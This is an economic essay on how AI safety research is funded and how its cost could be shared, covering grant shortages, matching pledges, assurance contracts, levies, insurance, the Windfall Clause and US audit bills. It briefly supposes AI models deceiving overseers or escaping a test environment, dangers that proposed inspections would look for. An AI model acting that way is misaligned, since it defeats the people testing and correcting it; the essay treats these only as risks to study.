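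### Money or people

Some funders no longer regard money as the main constraint. Coefficient Giving says that a shortage of staff time limits its impact most, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. Manifund estimates that Coefficient has the equivalent of 75 staff working on AI safety, or one for every $13 million it expects to commit in 2026.

A shortage of grantmakers has different consequences from a shortage of researchers. If Coefficient's staff cannot assess every good proposal, another funder with its own staff can help a great deal, even if it gives much less money. If there are too few researchers, more money may at first only raise their pay and move them between laboratories, though higher pay can increase the supply over time. Coefficient encourages its grantees to offer larger salaries to compete for talent, and it thinks many employees of AI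 companies could do more good by starting their own projects.

Small projects still struggle to find money. The platform grantmaking.ai distributed $1 million in 2026 to 33 of 581 applicants. Most applications may have been weak, and the platform screened out 143, but its reviewers endorsed 91. If all 33 winners were among these, 58 endorsed projects received nothing, and funding them at the average grant of about $30,000 would have cost less than $1.8 million. A fund for research on how to make AI systems accept correction, known as corrigibility, gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round.

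Most of the money is not open to general applications. Only six of the 13 funders on Manifund's list accept them, and they expect to give $142 million in 2026, about 8 percent of the total. The others mostly find projects themselves or invite proposals on particular topics. A researcher unknown to grantmakers may therefore find money very scarce in a field whose largest donor is short of staff.

Some kinds of work also have no dependable large funder. The Long-Term Future Fund closed partly because of friction over grants to individuals, companies and work close to policy, according to its managers. The Future of Life Institute has paused its fellowships for doctoral students. None of the large donors on Manifund's list makes research on how chatbots affect their users a main priority, though the OpenAI Foundation's programme touches on it. New small-grant schemes fill part of the gap. BlueDot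 Impact had made 1,276 grants by November, but they averaged about $7,000, which is too little to support a laboratory.

Spending on computing power can grow without any new researchers. If 1,000 outside researchers each used as much as Anthropic provides to each of its fellows, about $15,000 a month, it would cost $180 million a year. Experiments on the largest models would cost much more. Coefficient is encouraging its grantees to ask for larger computing budgets, so money evidently still limits some of the research, even where researchers are scarce.

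### Whether more money could do harm

Sceptics doubt that research on AI takeover deserves much money. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs one version of their case, in which AI can threaten humanity's existence only through human failings. Society already has good reasons to reduce those failings, the argument goes, so special spending on takeover scenarios is largely unnecessary. That conclusion is the weak step, and the paper acknowledges that it is open to debate. Better institutions might not lower the risk enough, and engineers would still need to learn how to detect a deceptive model.

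A more serious worry is that safety research can speed up the development of dangerous systems. Suppose the whole field lowers the risk by 0.12 percentage points a year, or 0.01 points a month. A project that lowers it by 0.005 points but also brings dangerous systems forward by a month does more harm than good, because everyone else loses a month of work. Learning from human feedback, which also made chatbots more useful, shows that the possibility is real. The worry applies much less to work such as testing safeguards or recording incidents.

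Most outside projects probably could not change the date by much, since companies already spend hundreds of times as much on building AI (see the capital-spending table). But a good idea can have an effect out of proportion to its cost. Gan finds that a fixed rule for dividing computing power works less well when safety research also advances capabilities.

In another reply to Impatient_Longtermist's post, a commenter observes that many people trying to reduce AI risk accuse one another of making it worse. The commenter would worry that $100 billion a year from a government could leave the world worse off than no spending. In slides from August 2025, Jones called that sum straightforward to justify. Jones's model cannot settle the disagreement, because spending can never raise the risk in its formula.

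Some funders already check whether proposals could do harm. In 2026 the organisers of the Survival and Flourishing Fund asked a panel of nine outside organisations to review 30 to 35 proposed grants because people disagreed about whether they would do more good than harm. The fund later recommended 115 grants in its main round. Such reviews take expert time, which Coefficient says it lacks. If budgets grow faster than funders' ability to judge proposals, harmful projects will be more likely to be funded.

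## Ways to divide the cost

Funders who agree that more research is worth buying still have to settle who pays. In the earlier example, A, B and C value the total amount of research, *G*, at 60, 25 and 15 times ln *G*. If they decide separately, A buys 60 units alone. Several rules could reduce A's share of the cost, but some would move part of the bill to B without producing any more research.

### Matching another funder's gifts

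Suppose A stops buying research directly and instead adds *m* units for every unit that B buys. A unit of research then costs B only 1/(1 + *m*), so B buys until

25/*G* = 1/(1 + *m*),

which gives *G* = 25(1 + *m*). B spends 25 whatever the rate, and A spends 25*m*. The best rate for A is 1.4, at which A pays 35, B pays 25 and *G* is still 60.

The total does not rise, because B spends the same amount at any match rate. A therefore pays the full price of each additional unit and stops where it would have stopped alone. This result depends on the logarithm. If a better rate led B to spend more, A's preferred rate would also increase the total. The table compares this match with other arrangements between A and B. C pays nothing in any of them.

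| | A pays | B pays | Total research | A's gain or loss | B's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate decisions | 60 | 0 | 60 | – | – |
| A commits to giving nothing | 0 | 25 | 25 | +7 | −47 |
| A matches at 1.4 to 1 | 35 | 25 | 60 | +25 | −25 |
| A matches at 3 to 1 | 75 | 25 | 100 | +16 | −12 |
| A and B subsidise each other | 60 | 25 | 85 | +21 | −16 |

B does worse under every alternative than when A and B decide separately, so it has a reason to refuse the match and wait. If B refused, A would have no research, and its best response would be to buy the 60 units after all. The match therefore works only if A can commit to giving nothing when B gives nothing.

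Hal Varian studied the value of such commitments in *Sequential Contributions to Public Goods* (1994). If A can decide first and cannot change its mind, it gives nothing and leaves B to buy 25 units. A loses about 52.5 in benefit from the smaller total but saves 60. Varian shows that actors who contribute in turn never supply more in total than they would if they decided simultaneously, and that the actor who values the good least would pay the most to go first. In a laboratory test of Varian's model, Gächter and colleagues (2010) also found lower totals when players moved in turn. However, when the first player gave nothing, the second sometimes punished them by giving less than was in the second player's own interest.

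Varian also considered letting each of two actors choose the rate at which it subsidises the other. In equilibrium, each pays in proportion to its benefit, and the total is efficient for the two actors. The last row of the table shows this case, with A covering about 71 percent of each unit and B 29 percent. The result requires each actor to know how much the other values research, and B would still rather not take part.

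### Matching in practice

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn finances, has made some of its recommendations as matching pledges since 2025, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. Under the terms in the fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*, applicants choose the matching rate, and the examples range from $0.25 to $4 for each outside dollar. If a group asks for its first $35,000 as an ordinary grant and the rest as a 2-to-1 match, and the fund recommends $100,000, the group has to raise $32,500 from others to collect the remaining $65,000. The fund's formula gives extra weight to applicants who accept such terms.

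These pledges are weaker commitments than the one A needs. They are not legally binding, and an outside gift counts even if the donor had already promised it or had never heard of the match, in which case the match has not changed what the donor gives. A funder who still likes a group that missed its target can support it in a later round, and a donor who expects this has less reason to give now. But saving money is not the programme's main purpose. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also wants its grantees to depend less on one source, and is willing to let other donors influence how much a group receives.

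Field experiments suggest that offering to match donations attracts some money, but that a higher match rate adds little. *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* (Karlan and List, 2007) reports an experiment that mailed fundraising letters to about 50,000 past donors to an American non-profit. Offering a match raised the amount given per letter by 19 percent, but rates of 2 to 1 and 3 to 1 did no better than 1 to 1.

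A large gift without conditions may work better still. *Matched Fundraising* (Huck and Rasul, 2011) describes an appeal by the Bavarian State Opera, which had a donor willing to give €60,000. The average donation was €132 when the letter only mentioned this donor, €92 when it offered a 1-to-1 match, and €74 when it mentioned no donor. List and Lucking-Reiley (2002) found that raising the announced seed money in a university campaign from 10 to 67 percent of the goal increased contributions almost sixfold.

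These results contradict Varian's prediction that an early gift replaces later ones. His model assumes that everyone already knows what the good is worth, but a household that receives a letter may take a large gift as evidence that the project is sound. A foundation with its own experts needs that evidence less. The experiments are therefore a better guide to how a leading donor could attract many small donors to AI safety than to how it could get another large funder to share the cost.

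### Pledges that depend on others

Under an assurance contract, each pledge takes effect only if enough others make one. Suppose a contract requires each of the ten equal actors from the earlier example, each with *v* = 10, to pay 10 units if all ten sign. If one refuses, the contract lapses and total funding falls from 100 units to 10. The actor that refuses saves about 9 units but loses research it values at about 23, so all ten have reason to sign.

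The weakness is again commitment, because a contract with a strict condition removes the temptation to free ride only if the signatories will let the project fail if anyone refuses. If nine actors have signed and the tenth refuses, the nine would still gain by going ahead with 90 units, so an actor who expects them to do so will hold out.

The same question determines how much a leading actor pays. As in the earlier negotiation, A pays for about 80 of the efficient 100 units as long as B and C know that it would buy 60 anyway. If A could commit to buying nothing when the contract failed, B would buy only 25 units and C would buy none. To avoid this, B would pay for up to about 59.7 units and C for up to about 20.8, which would leave A to pay for less than 20. The leader's share can thus fall from about 80 percent to about 20 percent even if the actors' wealth and the value they place on research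 stay the same.

Small donors give modestly more when they are promised a refund if the campaign misses its goal. List and Lucking-Reiley made this promise to some households, and it raised contributions by about 20 percent.

Tallinn used a conditional pledge to help start Lightcone Commons, a platform that pools donors' money. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) announced in July that Tallinn would give $10 million to the first round if other funders gave at least $10 million. Others had already tentatively pledged about $14.3 million. Dustin Moskovitz's $5 million was the only pledge the condition depended on, since the total without it would have been about $9.3 million. The smaller donors could therefore expect the condition to be met without them. Manifund reports that by November the platform expected to distribute about $45 million in the round. Both the condition and new wealth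 from AI shares may have contributed to this growth.

Lightcone Commons lets funders withdraw until they lock in their final amounts, and the round closes only when everyone has approved their own allocation. Funders then have two months to pay. Habryka says the platform will exclude anyone who defaults from all later rounds, which penalizes donors who value the platform's advice but not those who were already planning to leave.

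Under the platform's cost-sharing rule, funders who want to support the same project split its cost in proportion to the total each is giving in the round. If one is giving $10 million and another $5 million, the first pays two-thirds of the amount they both want the project to receive, and the second pays one-third. If the larger funder wants the project to receive more, it pays the rest alone.

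On shared grants, neither funder pays a higher percentage than it contributes to their combined budgets. But each funder chooses its own budget, so a very rich donor can still set a small one. A donor can also hide its interest in a project that others are likely to fund. *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, a post by one of the platform's paid evaluators, accepts that such tactics are possible but argues that they would be obvious to the other participants. This informal check suits a small group whose members can read one another's preferences. It would be harder to use in a pooled fund such as the Alignment Project, which does not publish what each backer gave.

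Tallinn's other pledge supports a prize for inspections between frontier developers. 杨 (2026), in *公益组织SFC设立ISPA前沿AI实验室互审奖金*, reports that an independent, non-governmental auditor would lead each inspection. A rival developer would work as the auditor's contractor, providing staff, computing power and AI models. The inspections would look for dangers that arise before a model is released, such as theft of the model or its escape from a test environment.

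Tallinn promises at least $5 million whatever others do, and up to $5 million more at a rate of $1 for every $2 from other funders. If others give $10 million, the prize reaches its maximum of $20 million and Tallinn's share falls from 100 to 50 percent. The unconditional part assures an auditor that some money will be available, while the matched part gives other donors a reason to join. Unlike the pledge to Lightcone Commons, the match also rewards partial success, because each $2 from others adds another $1 even if the prize never reaches $20 million. However much money is raised, the inspections still need the developers' consent, and a developer may not want a rival's engineers examining its security.

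### Levies and required spending

Voluntary rules work only if B and C are willing to take part. A government can make them pay, but it has to decide how much, and it can compel only the companies under its authority.

| Rule | Who enforces it | Who could escape | Who has to start it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy | Tax authority | Developers with no taxable business in the country | A government |
| Required spending share | Regulator with access to company accounts | Companies that relabel capability work as safety | A government, or the large developers together |
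| Liability | Courts, after the harm | Companies too poor to pay, or whose fault nobody can prove | A legislature or the courts |
| Compulsory insurance | Regulator and insurer | Developers abroad | A government |
| Windfall Clause | Courts, under a contract | A winner powerful enough to defy them | The competitors together |

In the example, a levy of 60 on A, 25 on B and 15 on C would pay for the efficient 100 units. A smaller levy might only crowd out A's own spending. If the government raised 40 in the same proportions, A would pay 24 of it and buy another 20 units itself. A would then spend 44 instead of the 60 it would spend without a levy, and the total would stay at 60. To increase the total, a levy has to raise more than the leading actor would have spent anyway.

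A government cannot observe how much each company values research, so it would probably base a levy on revenue. A 0.1 percent levy would raise about $105 million a year from Anthropic and OpenAI at their mid-2026 revenue. Fixed shares can reduce a leader's burden considerably, as they did for the United States when NATO members negotiated their contributions to common infrastructure.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes a way to spend a levy without asking officials what each project is worth. Developers would pay the government fees based on the risks they create. They could also contribute to research projects of their choice, and the fees would top up these gifts by a formula called quadratic financing. If the three actors give *x*ᴀ, *x*ʙ and *x*ᴄ to a project, it receives

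*G* = (√*x*ᴀ + √*x*ʙ + √*x*ᴄ)².

If the fees do not depend on these gifts, A gives 36, B gives 6.25 and C gives 2.25. The square roots of these gifts are 6, 2.5 and 1.5, which add up to 10, so the project receives 10 squared, or 100, which is the efficient amount. The fees supply the other 55.5. The formula works because it rewards an actor more for giving when others value the project too. But it also rewards cheating. If B divided its 6.25 equally between two supposedly separate companies, the project would receive about 122, and the fees would cover the difference.

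Companies could be required to spend a set share of their research budgets on safety, which would leave the money in their hands. *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (Bengio et al., 2024) calls on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. Everyone would pay at the same rate, so the organization with the largest research budget would pay the most in dollars but not a disproportionate amount.

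The requirement would greatly increase Anthropic's safety spending. A third of its computing bill for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026 would be nearly $2 billion, more than five times the earlier rough estimate for its safety work.

Companies could achieve much of that increase by reclassifying existing work, so a regulator would need a common definition and access to each company's records. The rule also would not make the research open, and developers might repeat one another's work in secret. Letting companies meet part of the requirement by paying into a fund for published research would reduce both problems.

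### Liability and insurance

Liability changes how much a developer has at stake rather than setting its share of the research budget. If the threat of lawsuits raised B's *v* from 25 to 70, B would buy 70 units and A would stop paying. Liability can therefore change which actor leads and increase the total, although A would again free-ride. Liability has less effect when the risk is a catastrophe, because the damages could exceed everything a company owns.

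*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes requiring frontier developers to buy catastrophe insurance from one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers). An insurer can charge riskier companies more, inspect them, refuse cover and pay for safety research. The proposal would ban insurers owned by the single company they cover, since they would have little reason to be strict.

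The case for a single insurer is that safety research is a public good. If several insurers competed, research funded by one would reduce claims against all of them, so each would wait for the others to pay. An insurer that covered every major developer would count the savings on all their policies. If the developers owned it as a mutual, it would in effect be a joint venture in safety research, and premiums would set each member's share of the cost. A mutual that covered A, B and C and counted all their benefits would buy 100 units of research. Without C, it would buy 85, and C would benefit from them for free. The largest developer would probably pay the largest premium, but a smaller and more careless one might pay more relative to its size.

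Even a mutual insurer that covered every developer would count only the losses it had to pay for. Harm above the policy limit, or harm for which no court would award damages, would not affect its research budget. Cristian Trout, who wrote the proposal, works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though he states that it did not fund the research.

Insurers in other industries have sometimes enforced safety codes, inspected how companies manage risk and paid for research. In other cases they have underpriced their policies to win customers, failed to co-ordinate with one another, or encouraged box-ticking that protects a company from lawsuits but not the public from harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* concludes that a suitable insurer is unlikely to emerge without a carefully designed mandate, so the scheme still needs a government to start it.

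### The Windfall Clause

O'Keefe and colleagues (2020) proposed the Windfall Clause, under which AI developers promise to give away a large part of any extraordinarily large profits. A company that thinks such profits are unlikely gives up little by signing. If the threshold were 1 percent of world output, a company would owe nothing until its profits exceeded $1 trillion a year.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, found that such a promise could also make an AI race safer. In their model, companies can move faster by taking less care, and one of them wins. Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability over the next company, measured so that complete safety costs 1. Let *e* measure how bad a rival's victory is for a company, from 0 (as good as winning) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). When Δ is smaller than *e*, the winner's chance of avoiding disaster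 is

*s* = Δ/*e*.

If Δ is 0.3 and *e* is 0.8, this chance is 37.5 percent. Now suppose the winner has to donate a share τ of its profits, and *d* measures how bad the donation is for a company on the same scale. The clause multiplies *e* by

(1 − τ)/(1 − τ*d*).

If τ is 0.5 and *d* is 0.2, *e* falls from 0.8 to about 0.44, and the chance of avoiding disaster rises to 67.5 percent. The winner keeps less, so losing is less painful and companies take fewer risks to win. On a scale where a safe victory without the clause is worth 1, the winner's expected payoff rises from 0.375 to about 0.61, and a loser's rises from 0.075 to about 0.34.

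A company outside the agreement would benefit from the safer race without giving anything up. To prevent this, Bova and colleagues make the clause an assurance contract that binds only if every competitor signs. This gives each company a veto, and a new competitor could appear after the others had signed. They also find that companies have more reason to join when the race is more dangerous, and rarely want to leave once they learn who is ahead. But a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt the legal proceedings against it, and a model of incentives to join cannot rule this out.

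The windfall clause is a poor way to pay for research now, because the money arrives only after a company has built a system valuable enough to produce the windfall. Much of the research should be finished by then. Donors could lend the money earlier and be repaid from the windfall, but only if they trusted whichever company earned it to keep its promise.

### Bills before Congress

The most prominent AI safety bills in Congress in 2026 would make developers pay for checks on their own models rather than contribute to a research fund. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes the draft Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June. The act would require frontier developers to hire licensed auditors to judge whether the developers' precautions against catastrophe were adequate. It would also authorise $100 million a year for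 the government's AI testing centre, ten times its current allocation.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. According to MINT Research (2026), the act would have the Department of Commerce oversee frontier developers, and Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a rival bill the same day. An article in Fortune (2026) defended the FRONTIER Act by comparing AI developers with public companies, which cannot audit their own accounts.

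An audit requirement would spread the cost of testing among developers, but perhaps not in proportion to their size. If an audit costs about the same for every frontier model, it will take a larger share of a smaller developer's revenue than of the leader's. The auditors might develop better tests, but they would have a commercial reason to keep them from competitors. The $100 million would come from taxpayers and could pay for open research, but the testing centre had stopped publishing its research by November.

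The audits also need a way to make companies act on the results. The June draft did not require a developer to follow its auditor's recommendations, although an aide to Trahan told Transformer that the final bill would. Transformer doubted that the draft would pass, because House Democrats had signalled strong opposition and Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical. The most disputed provision would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years, which could have removed state requirements before the federal ones had proved effective.
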